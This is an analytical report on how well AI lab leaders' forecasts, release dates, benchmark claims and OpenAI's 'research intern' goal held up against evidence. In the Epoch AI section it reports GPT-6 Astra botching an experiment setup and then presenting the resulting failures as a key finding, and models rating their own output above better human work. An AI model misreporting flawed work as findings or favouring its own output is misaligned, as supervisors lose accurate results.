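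Anthropic therefore probably passed 90% between May and September 2026, about 14 to 18 months after Amodei said it would take three to six. Redwood's guess in October 2025 was 9 to 15 months, so even the critic may have been slightly too optimistic. The prediction about "essentially all" code by March 2026 was wrong for the company as a whole, though it had come true for Cherny. The error shouldn't count heavily against Amodei, since he said only that this "may" happen.

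His forecast also deserves some credit. Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025, a month before he spoke. He predicted a rise from almost none of the code to nearly all of it in half a year, and at his own company it took about a year and a half. Anyone who had assumed in March 2025 that such a change would take five years would have been much further off. He was right about the direction but badly wrong about the speed, and he was too quick to say he had been right about both.

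Even a perfect forecast of the 90% figure could have left someone with a poor idea of how soon powerful AI would arrive. Redwood pointed out that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code, which raises AI's share of the code much more than it raises useful output. The same amended prospectus put the code contributed per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 average. Yet an independent group found that Anthropic was developing its AI only about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

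### Steady dates and moving dates

Legg has kept to nearly the same date for longer than any other leader of a major lab. In 2009 he wrote on his blog that for about ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AI in 2025. In 2011 he gave the three probabilities in the table, with even odds by 2028. In December 2025 he posted that since 2009 he had publicly predicted a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. That slightly simplifies the history, since the 2009 post names 2025, but a three-year shift over such a long period is very small.

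A forecaster who repeats the same date years later may have changed his opinion. Suppose that in 2011 Legg's probability for the arrival of human-level AI rose evenly from 10% by the end of 2018 to 50% by the end of 2028. It would have reached 38% by the end of 2025. Human-level AI hadn't arrived by then, so he should have ruled out the earlier dates and divided the 12 points remaining up to the end of 2028 by the 62 remaining in total, which gives a chance of about 19% by that date. To say 50% in December 2025, he must have seen something since 2011 that made him considerably more optimistic, and the success of language models would be a good reason.

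Legg's target may also have moved. The 2011 question was about AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. More recently he has talked about "minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of thinking expected of a typical person. That standard is easier in some ways, because a typical person can't do research mathematics, but harder in others, because typical people learn new jobs and understand what they see more reliably than AI has so far. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg will deserve a lot of credit, but it won't be quite what he forecast in 2011.

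Musk's dates have moved more often. After the 2020 forecast in the table, he posted in May 2022 that he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029. In March 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. The following month he said "next year, within two years". At Davos in January 2026 he said it might happen by the end of that year and would happen no later than 2027.

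Musk's 2024 predictions were mostly about the same deadline, the end of 2025, so they should count as one miss rather than several. The worst evidence against him is his longer record on self-driving cars, where he has missed many deadlines. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. In 2019 he said that Tesla would "for sure" have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it didn't launch a robotaxi service until June 2025, with a handful of cars in one city. It is therefore reasonable to add several years when Musk says "next year".

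But forecasters ought to change their dates when they learn something important, and many experts have moved theirs much further than Musk has. The research group AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in 2022, and their combined forecast gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by about 2060. In a survey a year later, the date for the same question was 2047. If such AI arrived in 2030, Musk's 2020 forecast would have been wrong by about five years and the 2022 survey's by about thirty.

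A forecast is suspect if its date always stays the same distance away, because new evidence should sometimes move the date earlier and sometimes later. If a leader has been saying "two or three years" for six years and never explains what went slower than expected, he or she is probably responding more to what audiences like to hear than to progress in AI. Musk's date was five years away in July 2020 and one or two years away in January 2026, so the distance shrank even though the date slipped by one and a half to two and a half years. By the end of 2027, it should be clear whether he was merely early or is still giving a comfortable answer.

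### Who keeps score?

Most published scorecards of AI predictions are unreliable because of how people choose the entries. Suppose a chief executive makes 20 forecasts, each with 70% confidence, and is perfectly calibrated, so 14 come true. A critic can list only the 6 that failed and an admirer only the 14 that came true, and both lists will be accurate. Leaders also choose selectively from their own forecasts. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that people like him had predicted in 2019 that models would be earning billions of dollars and helping to write code within five years. They may well have predicted this, but he didn't mention any of their predictions that failed.

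The twelve forecasts in the table aren't a random sample either. People remember them because they were bold or turned out to be wrong, so their average score would mean very little.

Timing causes a less obvious bias. A forecast that something will happen by the end of 2028 can come true at any time before then, but it can't fail until the year is over. If someone made ten such forecasts and three have already come true, a scorecard that counts only settled forecasts would show three out of three, although the other seven may all fail. Sceptics face the opposite bias, because a forecast that AI won't do something before 2040 can fail at any time but can't come true until 2040. A fair scorecard would list forecasts when people make them and score those with the same deadline together, once it has passed.

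People who make specific forecasts also tend to fare worse on scorecards. Amodei's 90% forecast attracted a detailed investigation because he gave a number and a deadline. Forecasts like "a few thousand days" or "a handful of years" are too vague to check in the same way. Redwood worried that its own criticism might discourage executives from making specific forecasts, and promised to praise those who made meaningful short-term ones. It suggested that they forecast which engineering tasks AI will be able to do on its own in the next 3 to 12 months, and how much AI will speed up a lab's engineers over that period.

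Nobody appears to publish systematic scores of AI executives' forecasts. The nearest thing is probably the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks several hundred experts, some from AI companies, for probabilities on precisely worded questions. It can compare groups of experts once the answers are known, but it doesn't grade chief executives on what they say in interviews. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus score their users, but chief executives generally don't forecast there under their own names.

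Bets would be another way to get leaders to commit themselves. In April 2024 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, offered to bet Musk $1 million that AI wouldn't be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025. Musk didn't accept the bet, which he would have lost. A million dollars is trivial to him, so he may just not have wanted to give a critic the attention.

A systematic record of lab leaders' forecasts wouldn't be hard to start. A university or newspaper could collect every dated claim about AI from a year's interviews, essays and earnings calls, and ask each speaker for a probability. If a speaker declined, several judges could independently estimate the probability that the wording implied. The project could then compare each leader's score with that of a simple rule, such as extending the trend in time horizons, because a leader with access to unreleased models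 ought to do better than a rule based on public data. Saying much about any one leader would take a few years, since most make only a handful of checkable forecasts a year.

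## Have new models arrived when and as announced?

Readers can check whether a lab kept to a release date within weeks or months, much sooner than they can check a forecast of AGI. Labs also tend to postpone models that disappoint them, so a missed date is a clue about progress.

### Promised and actual dates

| Model | What the company or its leader said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini Ultra | December 2023: early next year | Released 8 February 2024 |
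| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Opus | June 2024: later this year | Never released |
| xAI Grok 3 | July 2024: end of the year | Released 17 February 2025 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 12 February 2025: "weeks" | Released 27 February 2025 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 12 February 2025: "months" | Released 7 August 2025 |
| Meta Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025: previewed, with no date | Never released |
| xAI Grok 5 | August 2025: end of the year. November 2025: first quarter of 2026 | Apparently still not out in late September 2026 |
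| Meta Muse Spark | January 2026: new models over the coming months | Released 8 April 2026 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 24 March 2026, reportedly to staff: a few weeks | Released 23 April 2026 |

The labs predicted release dates best for models they had already trained. GPT-4.5 was nearly ready when Altman said it was "weeks" away, and it came out 15 days later. GPT-5 was still a plan to combine several systems into one when he said it was "months" away, and it came out almost six months later.

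Altman had also said in February that OpenAI would no longer release o3 separately. In April he said that o3 would come out within a couple of weeks after all, and GPT-5 in a few months, and OpenAI met both dates. He explained that combining everything had been harder than OpenAI expected, and that the company could now make GPT-5 much better than it had first thought. Any company would give the second reason for a delay, but the first was an admission, and he made it before OpenAI had missed a date.

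Musk gave his first date for Grok 5 before xAI had started training it. ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of models tested on a well-known set of puzzles, includes Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 between July and September 2026, but no Grok 5. xAI would be unlikely to release version 4.7 after version 5, so Grok 5 was probably almost nine months late by September. Grok 3 had been seven weeks late.

Meta never gave the public a date for Behemoth, so it didn't break a promise, although the Wall Street Journal reported that its internal target had slipped from April 2025 to June and then to the autumn or later. The preview is more troubling because Meta published test scores that outsiders never got a chance to check. It said the unfinished model beat GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. Anthropic did break a promise over Claude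 3.5 Opus, and its next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

Leaks about delays aren't fully reliable either. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta had put off its next model until at least May because of weak results, but the company released Muse Spark in early April.

Most of these delays are too short to matter for estimating when AGI will arrive, but they are more useful for judging the next announcement. A release date is usually accurate to within a few weeks if the model already exists, but is closer to a research forecast if the model hasn't been trained yet. A lab may now also delay a finished model for safety reasons, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

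### Was there a wall in 2024?

Two of the models in the table were part of a dispute in November 2024 about whether AI progress was slowing. The Information reported that Orion, which OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees didn't find it reliably better at coding. Bloomberg added that a new version of Gemini had fallen short of Google's hopes, and that Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor by less than Anthropic expected given its size and cost. Altman responded on X that "there is no wall".

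The reports were right about Orion. When OpenAI released it, Altman called it "a giant, expensive model" and warned that it wouldn't "crush benchmarks". Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw the model from its API.

Altman was right about AI as a whole. OpenAI had found another way to improve its models, by using reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before answering. It had released an early version of its first such model, o1, in September 2024, and it announced o3 five weeks after Altman's post. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI test, after OpenAI's models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%.

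Altman very probably knew about o3's early results when he posted, so he had good grounds for what he wrote. But he neither confirmed nor denied the reports that larger models trained in the old way were disappointing their makers. Anyone who read his post as a denial would have expected too much of GPT-4.5, but it was a much bigger mistake to conclude from the reports that AI was stalling. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave a more informative answer that December, saying that the low-hanging fruit was gone and "the hill is steeper", but that he still expected progress.

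Pretraining was also still producing gains, if OpenAI's later account is accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in September 2026, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". OpenAI has an interest in saying that its bets paid off, but outside analysts also suspected that a large increase in pretraining was behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

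### o3 before and after release

OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. No other model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it solved only about 10% when Epoch tested it. The released model also scored lower on the first ARC-AGI test, with 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The December model had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

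Some of the gap came from how much computing power OpenAI used per question. A model can attempt a question many times and then give its most common answer. Suppose it finds the right answer on 30% of attempts, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. A single attempt then has a 30% chance of being right, but the most common answer from several hundred attempts will almost certainly be right. In ARC Prize's cheaper test in December, o3 got six attempts at each puzzle. In the expensive one it got 1,024, which few customers would pay for.

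The model had changed too. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use, and ARC Prize added a note to its December post saying OpenAI had confirmed that the two versions differed. Epoch pointed out that the FrontierMath questions may also have differed, since OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch's own test used 290.

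None of this required anyone to lie. Mark Chen, who announced the FrontierMath result, said it came from "aggressive test-time settings", and OpenAI's chart showed a second, lower score close to the one Epoch later found. But few viewers would have known what those settings were, or guessed that the released model would score less than half as much. A candid announcement would have given the cost per question and said that the released model might be weaker.

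OpenAI was less open about its connection to the test. It had paid for FrontierMath and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only on the day OpenAI announced o3, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and admitted it should have told the contributors sooner. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but people would have read o3's 25% score more cautiously if they had known about OpenAI's funding and access.

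### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller relative of Behemoth, had come second on LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, but released a different version for people to download. That version ranked about 32nd when LMArena tested it.

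Meta did disclose the difference, in a chart's small print and a few words of its announcement. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. A Meta executive denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left Meta, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. He wasn't in charge of Llama 4 and had fallen out with the company's new AI leadership, but his account fits what LMArena found.

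Researchers led by Shivalika Singh later reported that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on LMArena before the launch. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the highest rating is reporting a real result, but luck can raise that rating even if all the versions are equally good. For example, if luck typically moves a version's rating by 10 points in either direction, the best of 27 will come out about 20 points too high on average.

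### Astra's 100% and 70.3%

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. The score depends on how few moves a player needs compared with people. But Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the same model scored 70.3% on the test's standard setup.

The setup is the software that passes each screen of the game to the model and sends the model's move back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two versions. In the standard one, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes it chooses to write from one move to the next. The other uses an adapter for OpenAI's models that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the record gets long.

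Astra's gap therefore has a different cause from o3's. OpenAI raised o3's score in December 2024 by using much more computing power, but Astra's higher score cost less than its lower one. In ARC Prize's September test of the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, the best standard score was 62.7% and cost about $26,000, while the run with the adapter scored 99.9% for about $19,000. At the low reasoning setting, the adapter raised the score from 17.5% to 98%.

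OpenAI had complained about the standard setup that summer. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company said it was "puzzled" that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on puzzle games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official score was 7.8% and OpenAI got 38.3%. That is almost five times the official score, but OpenAI wrote "tripled", probably because it used the public games, on which the model had scored 13.3% with the standard setup. The 7.8% came from games that ARC Prize keeps partly private.

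An elaborate setup can raise the score much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use the program to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games with this method, which also reran any game with a score below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Within a few weeks of its release, GPT-5.6 Sol had scores of 7.8%, 13.3%, 38.3% and 95.4% on what most people would call the same test.

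Comparing scores from different setups can easily exaggerate progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to OpenAI's use of GPT-6's 99.9% score, but the outlet was among many that had compared that score with GPT-5.6's 7.8%. Even ARC Prize lists the two scores in the same column, as 99.95% and 7.78%. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 to 62.7% for GPT-6. That was still a huge improvement in about two months, but it left over a third of the available points unearned.

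The choice of setup also decides which company is ahead:

| Model | With its maker's adapter | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Both scores are genuine. The 100% is more useful to a customer who wants to know what Astra can do, because OpenAI's own service offers the same memory features. For comparing the models' abilities under equal conditions, the standard scores are better. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games without special help, and it now publishes both results. OpenAI's September launch post put only the 99.9% in its opening summary. That was selective, but much less likely to mislead than Meta's LMArena entry, because customers could buy the model that had earned the score.

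Neither score shows that Astra is AGI, although OpenAI's Greg Brockman made claims to that effect in September. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but expected "loads of problems" with open-ended work in the real world. Users of GPT-6.2 did find some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported mostly negative feedback because the model, though it solved extremely hard problems, often failed to grasp what people wanted. Altman had acknowledged part of this at the launch, writing that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with".

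### Claims anyone can check

Outsiders have to trust whoever ran a benchmark, but anyone with the necessary training can check a mathematical result by reading the proof.

On 17 October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". When his site lists a problem as open, it means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already solved the problems. Weil deleted the post and said he had misunderstood.

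This was probably an honest mistake, since Bloom could expose a deliberate lie within hours. About a week earlier, Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had correctly described one such find as a feat of literature search. Weil, who was more senior, left out that detail when he repeated the news, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have asked Bloom first. By January 2026, AI systems were producing new solutions to a few Erdős problems, so someone who believed Weil's claim would have overestimated AI progress by only about three months.

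OpenAI made a far bigger claim a year later and supported it much better. On 26 October 2026 it released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In such a proof, every step is written in a formal language and a small program confirms that it follows from the axioms or earlier steps, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI or its model. But people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the announcement says, because the program would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

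A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. It also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026). The theorem is half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The other half, the "mass gap", was still unsolved in late November.

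OpenAI wrongly described earlier human work in both 2025 and October 2026. The papers that GPT-5 found in 2025 did contain solutions, and the mathematics in October 2026 was sound. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but judging how much of it is new takes someone who knows the field. This matters for timelines because extending a nearly complete human programme demonstrates less capability than developing the whole approach.

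### Questions to ask about a launch

Early reviews of a new model may not help much, because the company decides who gets to try it first. Marcus complained that enthusiasts had early access to Astra and sceptics didn't. These questions are more useful:

- Had the company finished training the model when it announced the release date?
- Can customers use the exact version that earned the score?
- How many attempts did the model make at each question, and what did they cost?
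- Did the older or rival models in the comparison have the same setup and the same questions?
- Who ran the test, who paid for it, and had the company seen the questions?
- How many versions did the company try before it published the best result?
- If the claim is a discovery, has an independent expert confirmed that it is new as well as correct?

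## Did OpenAI reach its goal of an automated research intern?

OpenAI's automated research intern is the clearest case of a frontier lab publicly setting a goal with a deadline and then reporting the result. In October 2025, the company said it aimed to have the intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, it said it had succeeded, and it published its definition of "intern" in the same post.

### What did "intern" mean?

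On the October 2025 livestream, Altman called two goals "plausible": "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* also quotes him calling these goals the "core thrust of our research program". In a post the next day, reproduced by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, he wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal," and added that OpenAI thought it was in the public interest to be transparent about it.

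Nobody said what the intern would have to do. Pachocki came closest to defining it when he said it would meaningfully speed up OpenAI's researchers, but he didn't say by how much. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, he also said the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", but he was probably just clarifying the phrase "AI researcher". TechRadar had to guess, and in *OpenAI roadmap revealed* it told readers to think of ChatGPT with added functionality.

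A more demanding version of the goal was circulating by March 2026. S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026) described an autonomous intern that could tackle specific research problems from start to finish, though this account is second-hand and the wording may not be OpenAI's. Descriptions of the 2028 system also varied, beginning with the one in TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*.

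| Date | Intern, due September 2026 | Researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Meaningfully speeds up OpenAI's researchers | Delivers larger research projects autonomously |
| March 2026, according to S5 Labs | Independently tackles specific research problems from start to finish | Makes scientific discoveries without human intervention |
| September 2026 | Carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment |

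An agent that needs a person to redirect it every hour could meet the September definition but not the March one. Still, the September wording is more specific than anything OpenAI said on the livestream, and it reasonably describes what a junior researcher does.

A company that defines its goal after seeing its results is unlikely to miss it. Suppose there were five reasonable definitions of "intern" and OpenAI had a 30% chance of meeting each one. If those chances were independent, it would have an 83% chance of meeting at least one. But a system that meets one definition is more likely to meet the others, so the real advantage would be smaller. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose its definition to fit its results, but it could have removed the doubt by publishing the definition before it had results.

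### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

Much of the evidence in the September post is about how heavily researchers use coding agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday to 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours a person works. A researcher could reach that by running six agents at once for a little over four hours. The total includes subagents, which are launched by other agents.

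Running time doesn't measure results. An agent that runs all night on a badly designed experiment adds as much to the total as one that solves a problem in the same time. A better model could even lower the figure by doing the same work in half the time.

The spending figures have the same weakness. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these figures from the prices it charges outside customers, not from its own computing costs. It also counted everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Since the 90th-percentile user spent about 12 times as much as the median user, a minority of heavy users probably accounts for much of the 3.1 average.

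Much of this heavy use was also very recent. OpenAI's chart of median spending rises sharply from late July, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools. Spending then kept rising. Citing a follow-up that OpenAI published on 18 November, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median had reached $2,400 a day in October, with an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

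Heavy use is some evidence that the agents are useful, because busy researchers would soon stop using tools that wasted their time. But the researchers don't pay for the agents, and OpenAI sells the same kind of agent to other companies. OpenAI repeated the 3.1 figure in a post about why business customers spend more on its products as models improve. To its credit, the post also repeated that people still set the research priorities.

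### How often the agents succeed

Success rates are much more relevant to the goal. OpenAI sampled a random 2% of its researchers' conversations with agents from January to July 2026. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose over the period. But in the most recent six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

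Those interventions don't count heavily against OpenAI, since its definition allows for human direction and human interns need plenty of it. It would be more useful to know how long they took, because a one-line correction takes a researcher almost no time, while an hour of explanation might take longer than doing part of the task oneself.

The November follow-up gave success rates for agents working without any human help:

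| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also differed by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users.

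A change in the mix of tasks could therefore raise the overall success rate even if the agents didn't improve. If researchers split their requests evenly between those two types of work, agents would succeed 52% of the time, but if three-quarters of the requests were for monitoring, they would succeed about 66% of the time. Such a shift may have happened, because monitoring was one of the uses that grew most between January and August, according to OpenAI's September data. OpenAI acknowledged in November that better choices about what to delegate might explain some of the improvement. The mix can also shift toward harder work as researchers come to trust the agents, which would lower the rate.

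OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its September figures. Suppose agents attempted 100 tasks, with 30 clear successes, 30 clear failures and 40 uncertain outcomes. The published success rate would be 50%. If only 10 of the 40 uncertain tasks were really successes, the true rate would be 40%.

The biggest gap between OpenAI's evidence and its definition is in task length. The definition includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher "a few days", but the longest tasks OpenAI discusses would take four to eight hours. Its chart of success over time also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This cutoff is statistically sensible, but it would exclude multi-day tasks if researchers seldom delegated them.

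In October, agents' success rate fell by roughly a quarter, from 46% to 35%, when task length doubled from about three hours to about six. As a rough extrapolation, if every further doubling had the same effect, agents would complete about 20% of tasks that take 24 hours, or three working days, without help. They would succeed more often with help, which the definition allows. OpenAI may well be right that its system can do such tasks, but it didn't say how often the system succeeds.

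The data probably understates OpenAI's progress because it ends too early. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the research intern he had wanted. OpenAI launched that model in September, and the company's success figures end in July. Some researchers may have used early versions, but most of the evidence probably comes from weaker models.

### What OpenAI admitted

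Some of the most convincing evidence in the September post is a drop in requests for technical help. Several teams had been holding office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI said that, as far as it knew, people hadn't moved their questions to another channel run by humans. Researchers wouldn't skip office hours just to make OpenAI's progress look faster, so this is good evidence that agents had taken over some work that people used to do.

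The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown significantly, which could explain part of the rise.

Besides warning about the pace of overall progress, OpenAI included other caveats that weakened its own claims. It said high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents wrote, though this figure is hard to interpret because choosing an experiment might take one sentence while coding it takes thousands of words. OpenAI also wrote that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Fortune called the post "unusually granular" and reported that Pachocki was warning of the dangers at the same time.

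The post even included figures that made OpenAI's safety restrictions look less disruptive, which a company that wanted credit for slowing down would have had good reason to leave out. In August, the company required researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved enough of it to other models to offset about 85% of the decline.

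The follow-up was candid about the quality of the agents' work. In interviews with OpenAI, researchers complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. People are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, but the survey at least addresses the original promise that the intern would speed researchers up.

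### Epoch AI's test on real work

OpenAI set and defined the goal, chose the measurements and graded the result. The best outside check comes from Epoch AI, which tests models on its own staff's work. In the first test, in early 2026, senior researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do his job, and they failed every task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version with six models and five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch graded the results by hand, using the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch was content to hand the task over to AI. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

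Epoch would have rejected every one of those pieces of work, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra, the model that Pachocki had reportedly called his intern, limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A human intern might make the same mistake, but a supervisor who didn't check the setup would get a false result.

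Epoch published results for newer models on 17 November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

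The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a reason to worry about OpenAI's success rates, which an AI classifier produced. OpenAI reduced the risk by counting only tasks for which the classifier could find out what had happened. Having researchers grade a few hundred of the same tasks by hand would show how much bias remained.

However, Epoch's results don't refute OpenAI's claim. The employee standard is higher than most people would set for an intern, and Epoch found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, the only kind OpenAI's definition covers. Epoch's staff also study AI rather than train it, while OpenAI's agents work with code and tools their users know well. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the models will always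 seem to fail at whatever is left.

Other outside evidence is less relevant. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete freelance projects, such as animations and architectural designs, to a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects to that standard and the best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 15.8%, compared with a best score of 2.5% when the index launched. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and few of the projects resemble AI research.

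OpenAI's mathematics results show that its models are very capable but still need a lot of checking. On 6 October the company released a collection of results from an internal model that went well beyond what you would expect of an intern. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. OpenAI recorded these corrections publicly, as a candid company should. But errors in an internal research project may be much harder to spot than a wrong sign in a published proof.

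### Was the goal met?

On a lenient reading, OpenAI probably reached its goal on time. Its researchers gave agents well-defined tasks every day, the agents completed many of them with some direction, and staff needed less help from each other as a result. The agents probably also sped the researchers up, which was all that Pachocki had promised in October 2025. This doesn't establish how much faster OpenAI's research as a whole became.

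A stricter reading would require the system to do what a good human intern does, which is to take a three-day task and usually return usable work with ordinary supervision. OpenAI hasn't shown that its system can do this. Its October figures for much shorter tasks and the errors Epoch found suggest that the system probably couldn't do it reliably in September.

OpenAI was fairly candid about this. It wrote that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements" and published enough detail for readers to see where the evidence fell short of the definition. But success is easy to report, so we don't know whether OpenAI would have been as open about a failure.

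### A testable goal for March 2028

The next deadline will be a harder test of candour if OpenAI defines the goal in time. Altman said in October 2025 that the company wanted to define it, but its descriptions so far differ on human involvement. In the 2025 description the system works autonomously, while in the September 2026 description it works under human supervision. These may be compatible, because a lab could supervise a system for safety even if the system didn't need help with its research. OpenAI should clarify what role humans would have.

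OpenAI should also say which parts of research the system must do. Epoch AI has published a list of more than sixty tasks involved in AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. OpenAI already uses this list to classify its agents' work, and could name the tasks that must reach a given rating by March 2028. If those tasks didn't include choosing research directions, OpenAI could meet its goal with a very good research assistant.

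A complete definition would also specify the length of the projects, the amount of human help, the maximum cost, the pass mark and the judges. For example, OpenAI could commit to choosing 100 new projects at random in late 2027, each of which should take one researcher one to three months. The system would get the same instructions as a new employee and at most two hours of a person's time per week. Outside researchers, bound by confidentiality agreements, would judge the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had done the work. OpenAI would claim success only if they accepted at least half.

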